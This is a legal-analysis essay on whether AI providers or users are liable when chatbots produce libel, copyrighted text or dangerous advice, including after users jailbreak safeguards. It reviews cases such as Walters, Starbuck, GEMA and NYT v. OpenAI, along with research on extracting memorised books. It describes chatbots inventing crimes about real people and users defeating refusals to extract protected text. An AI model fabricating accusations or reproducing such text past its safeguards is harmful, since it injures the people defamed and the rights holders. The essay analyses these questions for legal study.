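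A private person has an easier task. The law professor Eugene Volokh writes in Reason's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that a private plaintiff can recover for proven harm on a matter of public concern if the company was negligent. On a private matter, the Constitution might permit strict liability, but almost every state requires proof of negligence.

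### Volokh's argument for liability after notice

Volokh thinks the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as fully as it protects the *New York Times*. He reasons that although the program has no self to express, its answers are indirectly the company's attempt to give reliable information, and readers have their own interest in receiving them. He also uses the comparison to argue that the companies can be liable for libel, as the *Times* can.

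Volokh's main example is a man he calls R.R., about whom a chatbot invented a federal prosecution and quotations from the press. Volokh accepts that a company is very unlikely to know of such a falsehood when it designs the model. Once R.R. complains, an employee can search for the quotations and find that they don't exist. The company can then add the accusation to a list used to filter the model's answers. Volokh argues that if the company does nothing and the model keeps repeating the accusation, the company acts with knowledge that it is false or recklessness about whether it is. He cites *Harte-Hanks*, a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a newspaper lost after nobody there listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff.

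Volokh asks only for reasonable steps, because he expects the filter to miss some versions of the accusation and to block some harmless mentions of the person. He also would not make a company investigate when the subject disputes a statement that the model accurately repeated from a credible source. Feng proposed much the same rule for Germany, but started from the premise that the provider generates nothing, while Volokh treats the provider as the creator of the program that generates the output.

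In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh argues that a general warning that a model makes mistakes is no defence, though companies often rely on one. A newspaper could not accuse John Smith of molesting children and escape liability by adding that the report might be inaccurate. The warning may bind the user under a contract, but the person libelled never agreed to it. Volokh makes an exception for fiction, parody and hypotheticals, because readers would not take them as statements of fact. He doubts that this exception covers chatbots while their makers advertise them as reliable.

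In *Large Libel Models?*, Volokh (2023) concedes some of the argument's drawbacks. Judges and juries would have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible. A tentative answer can also be useful to someone starting to research a subject, and according to Reason's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh considers this perhaps the strongest argument for immunity.

### Walters v. OpenAI

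Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described as apparently the first libel suit over a chatbot. In 2023 a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit that had nothing to do with Walters. The summary falsely named Walters as the defendant and described claims of fraud and embezzlement, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). The supposed victim was the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights organisation.

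Asking for a summary is an ordinary use of a chatbot, but OpenAI's defence resembled an argument about jailbreaking. In a court filing, OpenAI (2023) accused the journalist of having "misused the software tool intentionally", against its terms and repeated warnings, and of spreading a story he knew to be false. It also called ChatGPT a tool, not a publisher. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case on these grounds, in a one-page order that gave little explanation.

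Judge Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. She found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had also admitted that he did not believe it, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) treats this admission as one of the main reasons for the result. Walters also failed to show fault, because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this answer would probably be false. *OpenAI Wins Defamation Case Over ChatGPT's Invented Allegations* reports that Cason credited OpenAI with "industry-leading efforts" to reduce such errors and held that its extensive warnings ruled out actual malice.

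Law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought the case so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He noted that if OpenAI's disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is no point in bringing such suits. Treating disclaimers as enough would contradict Volokh. But the reader in the case before Cason didn't believe what he read, and a warning deserves more weight when the reader heeded it. If the same request had come from a trusting reader who then cancelled an interview with Walters, OpenAI would have had to rely mainly on its lack of fault.

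In the libel case, the court treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors as evidence that it had not been careless. Under Section 230, however, a provider may lose its defence by steering its model's answers.

### Starbuck and Wolf River

Robby Starbuck, the plaintiff in *Starbuck v. Google*, had complained, as Volokh recommends. Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, alleges that in 2023 Google's chatbot Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He posted about it on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, then wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025 that reached Google's legal department.

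The plaintiff is suing over 22 statements that, he alleges, Google's AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Some accuse him of rape, of having a criminal record and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damage. It did not rely on Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. On 24 July 2026 Adams rejected all three arguments, which let the case continue to discovery.

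Judge Adams's reasoning on publication shows how little a plaintiff needs at this stage in Delaware, where a judge asks only whether success is conceivable. Starbuck said that two people had approached him about things they had read in Google's AI tools. He also cited, as an admission, an AI output stating that 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google replied that Starbuck could not call its AI a habitual source of falsehoods and then ask a court to believe this one answer. As a matter of evidence, Google's argument is stronger, because a chatbot that invents an ex-wife can also invent a number of users. Adams accepted the figure only as a possibility and warned that Starbuck might find it hard to prove who had received the statements.

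Actual malice depends mainly on the letters. Nobody had given Adams copies, so she did not know which falsehoods they listed. She held it was possible that the letters identified the same 22 statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, who then did nothing. If Starbuck proves that, his case will closely match Volokh's theory. If the letters contained only a general complaint that the AI kept defaming him, Google can argue that it had no particular accusation to block.

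Google also raised something like a jailbreak defence. Starbuck claims that the AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered" bias against him, and Google wanted Judge Adams to infer that manipulative inputs had produced this admission. She refused because at this stage she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. She did not hold that manipulation is irrelevant, so Google can raise it again once the evidence shows what the prompts were.

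She distinguished *Walters* because Cason had evidence about the reader and the warnings when ruling, and because Delaware law does not require proof that the recipient believed the statement. A jailbreaker's disbelief may therefore matter less in Delaware than it did in Georgia. Google can still argue that no reasonable person in that reader's place would have taken the output as fact.

*Wolf River v. Google* has evidence of harm that *Walters* lacked. Late in 2024, salespeople at Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in state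 court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July Wolf River asked to have it sent back, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The case was still pending in February 2026, when Krista Baughman, one of Starbuck's lawyers, discussed it in the Daily Journal.

If Wolf River's account is right, customers made ordinary searches, believed the answer and took their business elsewhere, so Google can't blame them for the statement. If the courts also treat Wolf River as a private figure, it will probably have to prove only negligence.

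### A reader who asked for the lie

The user who jailbroke a model to get the fraud story is a different kind of reader, because if he told the model to invent the crime, he knows it is invented. In his discussion of blocking, Volokh expects few people to evade a filter deliberately, and thinks those who do will probably realise that the results are unreliable and so think no worse of the person described.

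A user who wanted material for a smear plausibly doesn't believe what he got the model to say, but some users will. A man who already suspects a woman of wrongdoing may take the model's refusals as a sign that the company is hiding something, and trust the answer more because it was hard to get. The provider would then have to show that no reasonable person in his position would have believed it. His prompts would be the best evidence. A request to make up a crime helps the provider much more than a request to find out what she did.

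The woman may also have obtained the answer herself, perhaps to see whether the model would repeat the story. A statement that only she received is not published. Getting a friend to type the prompt may not help, because American courts generally treat a person who arranges for someone to libel her as having consented. In Starbuck's case, Adams left open whether some of the statements reached anyone except Starbuck, whose lawyers will have to identify other recipients.

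A test of this kind can still give the provider notice. If the woman sends the provider the answer with evidence that it is false, the provider knows about that accusation, however she obtained the answer. But if she could get the answer only by defeating several safeguards, it is weak evidence of what ordinary users will see.

Most of the damage will usually come later, when the user posts the story. The user is then a publisher too, and Volokh cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that someone who repeats a libel is liable even if he expressly says he doesn't believe it. The user's readers don't see the prompt, the refusals or the provider's warning, so the reasons that helped OpenAI against Walters don't apply to them.

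It is less clear whether the provider must also pay for the damage done by the post. American courts often hold an original publisher liable for repetition it could reasonably have expected. The woman would argue that people who jailbreak models to produce smears usually mean to use them. The provider would respond that its private reply deceived nobody, and that the user caused the harm by separately deciding to lie to the public. That argument is persuasive if the provider had no part in the posting, but it is much harder to make if the provider also runs the social network where the post appears.

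Until someone complains, the provider also has a good defence on fault, because it can know that jailbreaks happen without knowing about this story. If the woman in the story is a public figure, she would almost certainly fail to prove actual malice. If she is a private figure, she could still allege negligence, and the dispute would then be about the quality of the provider's safeguards.

Volokh's test would require a provider to try to block the accusation after receiving a complaint. Reasonable steps would defeat a claim of knowing falsehood, even if a later user got around them. Under American law, then, the jailbreak helps the provider mostly as evidence of what the reader believed and how careful the provider was.

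### The EU hosting exemption

European companies more often begin by claiming to be hosts. The EU's hosting exemption lasts only until a host knows of illegal content and fails to remove it promptly. It comes from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. It limits liability for damages, but a court can still order a host to end an infringement.

The EU's Court of Justice has also required the host to be neutral. A company cannot use the exemption if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Automatically ranking or recommending videos does not necessarily count as an active role, and *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) cites the Court's *YouTube and Cyando* judgment on this point.

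Binns and Edwards described one difficulty with applying the exemption, which is that the user of a chatbot does not provide its answer. The neutrality requirement adds another, because the company trained the model, wrote its instructions and chose its filters, so its role is hard to describe as passive. The exemption fits better if the user pasted in a complete libel and the service only stored it in the chat history.

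A company outside the exemption is liable only if a court finds that it broke some other law, usually the national law on libel or personality rights.

### Google's own words

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for "scam". Google's AI Overview described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed the supposed methods, including subscription traps, and advised customers what to do. The system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February, but a similar overview appeared on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

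On 28 May, the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) granted an injunction against Google covering most of the statements. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law distinguishes direct from indirect interferers. An ordinary search engine is an indirect interferer, which has to act only once someone tells it of an obvious violation. The court treated Google as a direct interferer because the overview was its own content. The claimant does not have to prove fault to obtain this kind of injunction.

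The judges reasoned that the overview answered the query in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings, and made connections that none of the linked pages contained. They added that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had excused search engine operators from checking their results because people could not use the internet without search engines. The Munich judges saw no such need for an AI summary, since the links already let people find what they want.

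Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the sources. The court compared the overview to a front-page headline that makes sense on its own. A newspaper is liable for such a headline even if readers could learn the truth from the article. Volokh had made a similar newspaper comparison to argue against relying on disclaimers. In *Walters*, however, Cason gave the warnings much more weight.

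The court thought a duty to check might arise only after a complaint. It did not have to decide this, because Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the publisher complained. But it refused to limit the duty to obvious violations. Such a limit might have left the publisher with no remedy, since it could not sue the linked websites for something they never wrote. This argument is weaker for a jailbreak, because the victim can sue the user if she can find him.

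The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression little weight. They reasoned that an opinion produced by an algorithm does not express a person's conviction, and that offering the overview was mainly a business activity. Volokh argues for much stronger protection of AI answers because he also counts readers' interests.

Vetrugno sees the German rulings converging and concludes, too broadly, that companies must now answer for whatever their generative systems tell people. The Munich ruling is an interim decision by a first-instance court. Four days later, a Berlin court found that Google had not itself used a perfume maker's trademarks when AI Overviews mentioned cheaper imitations, according to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). Those overviews stayed close to the search results and linked to a source for every statement. The legal question differs between trademark and libel law, but both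 courts considered whether a user would see the text as Google's own communication. A third court, in Hamm, has allowed an appeal in an unfair competition case to the Federal Court of Justice, which may soon clarify the matter.

The user's query did not decide the Munich case. Google objected that the publisher had not specified the search terms, but the court replied that the text of the overview was enough to define the injunction. It added that Google's own autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The case is a poor guide to jailbreaks because any steering of the user towards the accusation came from Google.

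In the Hamburg case, Grok's account on X publicly replied to a user on 6 August 2025 with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaign group that denies receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) ordered xAI not to repeat the claim about Campact. It held that xAI ran the account and had at least adopted the claim by presenting it there. The court also reasoned that readers would not discount the claim merely because a machine had made it, since Grok described its answers as based on facts.

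The order is short, and xAI, which had a chance to respond, offered no evidence that the claim was true. The judges did not discuss what the user had asked. Their reasoning would be awkward for xAI in a jailbreak case on X, because xAI's own account would publish the answer to everyone. The company could not argue that the only reader knew the truth, or that the user had chosen to post it.

### A false advertisement

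The Court of Justice took a different approach in *Russmedia*, a data protection case about a Romanian classified advertising website. In August 2018 an unidentified person posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court found for Russmedia because it was only a host.

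According to *Data protection* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment of 2 December, Russmedia was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement. A website like Russmedia's must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent, and normally refuse publication if neither is true. It must also take security measures against copying. The hosting exemption doesn't relieve it of these duties, even if it deletes the advertisement quickly.

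Woods warns against reading too much into the judgment. The Court relied on the special rules for sensitive data, which include claims about a person's sex life even when they are false. It also interpreted the old directive, whose wording on data protection differs from the Digital Services Act's. The judgment leaves the hosting exemption in place for other claims, such as ordinary libel. The Court did not explain how a site could find sensitive data without scanning every advertisement, which looks very much like the general monitoring that EU law forbids.

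The dishonest user in *Russmedia* is the nearest thing in these European cases to a jailbreaker, although nobody in the case prompted a model, since he misused the service by pretending to speak for the woman. His deceit did not excuse the company, because the identity check exists to catch people like him. The same reasoning could apply to a provider that publishes sexual images of real people that its users generate. It applies less easily to an image that stays in a private chat, because the Court stressed how hard it is to erase something once anyone on the internet can copy it. The judgment would help the woman in the fraud story less, since an accusation of fraud is not sensitive data in this sense.

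She would probably do better under the approach of the Munich court, which considered how a reasonable user would see the statement in its full context. If the jailbreaker wrote the accusation himself and the model only polished it, a court could conclude that the provider had not adopted it as its own. If the model supplied the details about the bank and the missing money, the text would contain claims found in no source, just as Google's overview did. She could then seek an injunction without proving fault, but German courts fine a company for breaching such an order only if it was at fault. The provider might therefore breach the order without being fined if a later user got past a good filter and obtained the story again.

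## Who makes the copy when a user extracts protected text from a model?

A German court has held OpenAI, not ChatGPT's users, responsible for copies of song lyrics that the chatbot produced. American courts have not decided the question, and in London the claimant dropped it before judgment. These copyright cases are useful for thinking about jailbreaks because Section 230 does not cover intellectual property. A provider cannot end one early by arguing that someone else supplied the content, so a judge may have to decide whether the user or the company made the copy.

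### Text inside the model

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word in its training texts. The model can then reproduce long passages from some of those texts. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call getting the passages out extraction. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The amount memorised varied by model and by book, so a model may contain much of one plaintiff's work and little of another's.

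Providers of commercial chatbots try to prevent extraction, but *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models.

An extracted passage can matter in court both as a new copy, which appears on the user's screen, and as evidence that the model contained the text before anyone typed a prompt. If the law also treats the text inside the model as a copy, the provider made that copy, whatever the user did later.

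### The photocopier and the video service

In American law, anyone who copies a protected work without permission or a defence such as fair use infringes directly. The owner does not have to prove that the copier knew about the infringement or intended it. Because this rule is strict, courts also require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant must have committed the act that caused the copy. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California refused to hold an internet access company directly liable when its computers automatically copied Scientology texts that a user had posted.

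The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal judges in New York, applied the idea to television in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Cablevision let its customers record programmes on the company's central servers. The court held that the customer who ordered the recording made the copy, and compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers.

An AI company can argue that its chatbot, like a photocopier, is a machine controlled by its user, and that someone who works past several refusals to get an article has operated it deliberately. But a photocopier's customer brings the book, whereas the text of a memorised article comes from the model. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on a similar distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). He wrote that video-on-demand services respond automatically to their users, as photocopiers do,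 but "They choose the content."

OpenAI chose its content less selectively than a video service, which picks each film. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted a broad range of text and did not target news. It used a filtered version of a public index of billions of web pages and built its own data sets, some of which included news articles. OpenAI probably never considered most of these articles individually, but unlike the owner of a copy shop, it decided what went into its system.

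The company's efforts to prevent copying are weaker evidence than they may seem, because conduct can be "volitional" without any intent to infringe. Direct infringement does not require that intent. A provider can try to stop its model from reproducing an article and still cause the copy if the attempt fails.

A copy does not have to be word for word. In 2025, a New York federal court let authors continue a direct infringement claim against OpenAI over ChatGPT's outputs. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the court thought a jury could find that a detailed summary of a novel and an outline for a sequel were substantially similar to the author's work because they repeated its plot and characters. The court contrasted these outputs with summaries of news articles, which repeated facts that nobody owns.

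### Did the New York Times hack ChatGPT?

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, attaching 100 examples in which a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 had allegedly reproduced several paragraphs of the newspaper's journalism. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI (2024) alleged that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The company said that nobody can ordinarily use ChatGPT to "serve up Times articles at will". Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the newspaper, replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

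Both descriptions could be accurate, because a test designed to find copying can show that the model contains the articles without showing that ordinary users ever see them. Whether users see them mattered most for the Times's claim of contributory infringement, which makes one party liable for helping another to infringe. The Times made this claim in case a court decided that users, not OpenAI, had made the copies. To succeed on it, the Times had to show that some users had infringed. Its own tests of the chatbot did not count as infringement, because a copyright owner does not infringe its own copyright.

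Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss the contributory infringement claim in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), which also covered lawsuits by other news publishers. OpenAI and Microsoft relied on *Matthew Bender v. West* (1998), where a legal publisher's contributory claim failed because it could not show that anyone but its own lawyer had copied its books. Stein thought the news publishers had offered more, because they had over a hundred pages of examples and alleged that infringement by users had been "widely publicized". He also remarked that at least two examples from another plaintiff, the Center for Investigative Reporting, showed how easily users could infringe.

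This reasoning is open to challenge if most of the examples came from the plaintiffs' own tests, as the lawyer's copies did in *Matthew Bender*. But Stein was deciding only whether the claim was plausible, and he expected the exchange of evidence to reveal more examples. OpenAI was still pursuing the point in March 2026, when it asked the court for the prompts behind the newspaper's exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

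The companies also argued that they had not known of particular infringements. For this claim, the Ninth Circuit required actual knowledge of specific infringements or wilful blindness to them, but the Second Circuit required only that a defendant had reason to know. Stein applied the Second Circuit's rule and found the allegations sufficient, partly because the Times had told the companies that their tools infringed its works.

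Finally, OpenAI and Microsoft cited *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court protected the seller of a video recorder because the device had many lawful uses. Stein distinguished the case on two grounds. Sony had no further contact with its customers after the sale, while OpenAI answers every prompt, and Sony had not used copyrighted programmes to build the recorder. He preferred the comparison with *Kalem v. Harper Brothers* (1911), because Kalem had supplied the work itself and not just the equipment for showing it. The company had made an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur* and sold it to distributors, who arranged the screenings.

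### Cox v. Sony

Less than a year later, on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the rule Stein had applied. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet access provider, because it kept serving subscribers after learning that they were pirating music, and a jury had awarded the companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) reports that Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven justices, and that Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the outcome but not the reasoning.

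Thomas held that a company is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A plaintiff can prove this intent in two ways. One is to show that the company induced infringement, which the Court defined as actively encouraging it "through specific acts" (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026). The other is to show that the company tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Liability cannot rest only on "knowledge of infringement and insufficient action to prevent it" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable*, 2026).

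Sony argued that Congress's decision to give internet companies a safe harbour from some copyright claims supported broader liability. The Court answered that a defence to liability does not create more liability. Sotomayor would have left room for other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting, but Mayer Brown (2026) notes that she thought Cox lacked the necessary intent anyway.

An AI company is therefore not contributorily liable for a jailbreaker's copying merely because it knows its model can reproduce articles. A publisher's letter adds to the company's knowledge but does not prove intent. Neither of Thomas's two routes to liability fits a jailbreak, because a company that trains its model to refuse is not encouraging people to copy, and a general chatbot has many lawful uses. The result would probably be different for a company that advertised its chatbot as a way around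 paywalls. *Taamneh* had already limited liability for aiding terrorism in a similar way.

In June, the Times dropped its contributory infringement claim against OpenAI, as the music publisher Concord had already done in its case against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The Times tried to replace it with a claim that Microsoft had built a computing platform specifically to help OpenAI infringe. In August, Judge Stein refused to allow the new claim. He also dismissed for good the newspapers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, in an order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

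Cox, however, only connected its subscribers to the internet. It did not store the songs or produce the copies, and *Cox* does not protect a company that infringes directly. Who makes the copy therefore matters more now. If the user does, the publishers have lost their main claim against OpenAI over that output. If OpenAI does, it is liable without proof of intent unless it has a defence. Its knowledge can also increase the damages, because a court can normally award up to $30,000 in statutory damages for each work, but up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

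A provider may also be liable for vicarious infringement, which the Times alleged in its original complaint. This applies when a company profits from infringement that it has the right and ability to stop. In *Cox*, the Supreme Court had agreed to review only contributory liability (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A provider that can filter answers and close accounts looks more exposed to a vicarious claim than to a contributory one, though the plaintiff would have to show that the provider benefited financially and directly from the copying.

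### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule that its use of news articles was fair. Fair use depends partly on how far the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market. Unlike under the rule on volitional conduct, the difficulty of extraction clearly matters here, because a model that rarely reproduces articles is less likely to replace a newspaper subscription.

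OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' works and found 24 cases of word-for-word copying, or about one in 830,000 conversations. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. OpenAI's expert also used over 9,400 adversarial prompts to try to make the model copy 19 articles, and obtained an average of 2.3% of their content. Experts for three groups of publishers used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public cannot use. By OpenAI's account, they obtained parts of less than 2.6% of those publishers' works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each.

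These figures come from a defendant, OpenAI, which chose how to present them, but they are still good evidence that ChatGPT's users seldom receive copied articles. They don't show as clearly that the copying never matters, because OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week. If each had one conversation and the rate stayed the same, about 1,200 conversations a week would contain copied text. The rate may also have been higher in the past. In March, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against such copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

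In a footnote to the motion, OpenAI concedes that a claim about any particular output would need a separate analysis. Stein could therefore rule that training is fair use without deciding who copied the article in a given answer. The publishers opposed the motion in October. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that on 2 November they were still waiting for a ruling in the case, which covers 10.8 million works. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, wants the court to separate training from outputs. It considers training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in its answers.

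### Nine German songs

GEMA, the society that licenses music in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich regional court largely ruled in its favour. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), so users did not have to defeat a safeguard to get them.

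The court found copying both inside the model and in its answers. After comparing the training data with the outputs, the judges were convinced that two versions of the model contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced. They treated this as a copy under German law, although OpenAI had argued that the model stored only statistical correlations. OpenAI also argued that its users were responsible for the copies in the answers.

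Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* sets out the judges' several reasons for rejecting that argument. They found that the prompts were simple and that the models, not the users, had determined the specific content of the answers. They also found that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, designed the models and was responsible for their memorising the text. In 2026, the same court took a similar view of libel when it treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement.

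The Munich court found OpenAI at least negligent because the company had known about the risk of memorisation since 2021, and refused to give it six months to adapt, according to Storyboard18's *Munich court rules ChatGPT infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics*. Under *Cox*, the same general knowledge would not have made OpenAI contributorily liable. The results are compatible because the Munich court treated OpenAI as the infringer rather than as a contributor to someone else's infringement.

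Under the ruling, OpenAI has to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose information about its use of them and pay damages. The ruling may be overturned, since Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists an appeal as pending before Munich's higher regional court.

### Getty Images and the blocked prompts

A week before the *GEMA* ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images' case against Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty, a photo agency, originally complained that the model's pictures copied its photographs. According to Kangxin's *Getty Images v Stability*, Stability called Getty's examples "contrived", much as OpenAI had complained about the Times's exhibit.

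In Getty Images v Stability AI, the court never ruled on Getty's claim about the model's outputs, because Getty abandoned it after Stability blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced the copies. Mishcon de Reya observes that Getty had in effect got the remedy it wanted, and that the question remains open for another claimant. Blocking a handful of prompts is an easy way to end such a claim, but other prompts might still produce the same pictures.

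The court decided that the model's weights were not an infringing copy, so Getty lost its remaining copyright claim. *GEMA* points the other way, though the two courts applied different laws to different models. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over some past outputs. Getty had complained that Stable Diffusion put Getty's watermarks on the pictures it generated. The court held Stability liable for some of them, accepting that a company can be liable for a mark in an output even though a user wrote the prompt. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal in this case too.

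### Does it matter how hard the user tried?

None of these courts accepted or rejected the argument that responsibility shifts from the provider to the user when a text is hard to extract. Stein allowed the contributory claim without deciding whether the Times had hacked anything, and that claim is no longer in the case. In London, the dispute over contrived examples ended when Getty withdrew its claim about the model's outputs.

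The Munich court mentioned that the prompts were simple, so OpenAI could try to distinguish *GEMA* if a user had defeated its safeguards to get the lyrics. But the court's other reasons would still apply, because OpenAI would have chosen the training data and designed the model, and the model would have produced the words. If the lyrics inside the model already count as a copy, OpenAI would also have infringed before the user entered any prompt.

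An American provider has a better argument, because the Second Circuit gives weight to who operates the machine. Even there, the source of the text should matter more than the number of attempts. A user who pastes an article into a chatbot and asks for it back has supplied the text himself. If he gets the same article out of the model's memory, the provider has supplied it, even if the extraction took a thousand prompts.

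## Is the provider liable for a careless or defective design if the user broke the safeguards?

A provider can be liable even if the user broke its safeguards. Under negligence and product liability law, a company must plan for misuse it can foresee, and every large provider knows that some users will get past its safeguards. The injured person still has to prove that better safeguards were feasible and would probably have prevented the harm. The best-known American cases have settled or are still at an early stage, and much of the answer therefore comes from older cases about machines and books.

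If a chatbot advised a man who then shot someone, the victim can bring a claim over how the company built and ran the chatbot, regardless of who counts as the author of its answers. Quinn Emanuel suggests that AI developers may be more exposed to such claims than to those Section 230 usually defeats.

### What the injured person has to prove

To win a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the provider owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company, and thereby caused a harm for which the law gives compensation. Proving causation means showing that the harm would not have happened without the failure, and that it is the sort of harm that made the conduct careless, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. The first can be difficult to show in a jailbreak case, because a better filter might have changed nothing if the user could have found the same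 instructions on an ordinary website.

Duty is hardest to establish when a user injures a stranger. American law doesn't generally require anyone to control another person or warn others about him unless a special relationship exists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court found one between a psychotherapist and a patient who had talked of killing a young woman, and held that the therapist had to take reasonable steps to protect her. A provider will reply that it has no such relationship with its users. The plaintiff's best answer is that the company did more than fail to intervene, because its own product contributed to the injury, and a company that creates a risk owes ordinary care to the people it endangers.

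A claim for defective design is a form of strict liability, and courts use two tests for it. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. California reserves this test for products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. Hardly anyone knows from experience how well a chatbot should resist a determined attacker, but most parents would expect a homework tool not to coach a child in self-harm.

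The other test weighs the risks of the design against its usefulness. In many states the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design, a feasible change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

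For a chatbot, the alternative design might be a filter on answers, a rule that ends a conversation after repeated refusals, or human review of suspicious accounts. The plaintiff would need an expert to show that the change would probably have stopped this user, since a filter that catches most attacks might still have missed this one. A rival's performance can help prove that a better safeguard was feasible, and FAR.AI's estimates show how widely companies differ. But a safeguard's drawbacks include the lawful answers it blocks, as Anthropic found with its new filter.

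Strict liability for defective design is therefore less strict than its name suggests. The provider can't escape liability by proving that its engineers were careful, but it can use much of the same evidence to show that no better design was available.

It is also uncertain whether a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell gravely ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide what was safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher wasn't strictly liable, because product liability law covers a book's paper and binding, not the ideas in it. The judges suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be different. A provider will compare its model's answers to the encyclopaedia, and a plaintiff will say the complaint is about the software.

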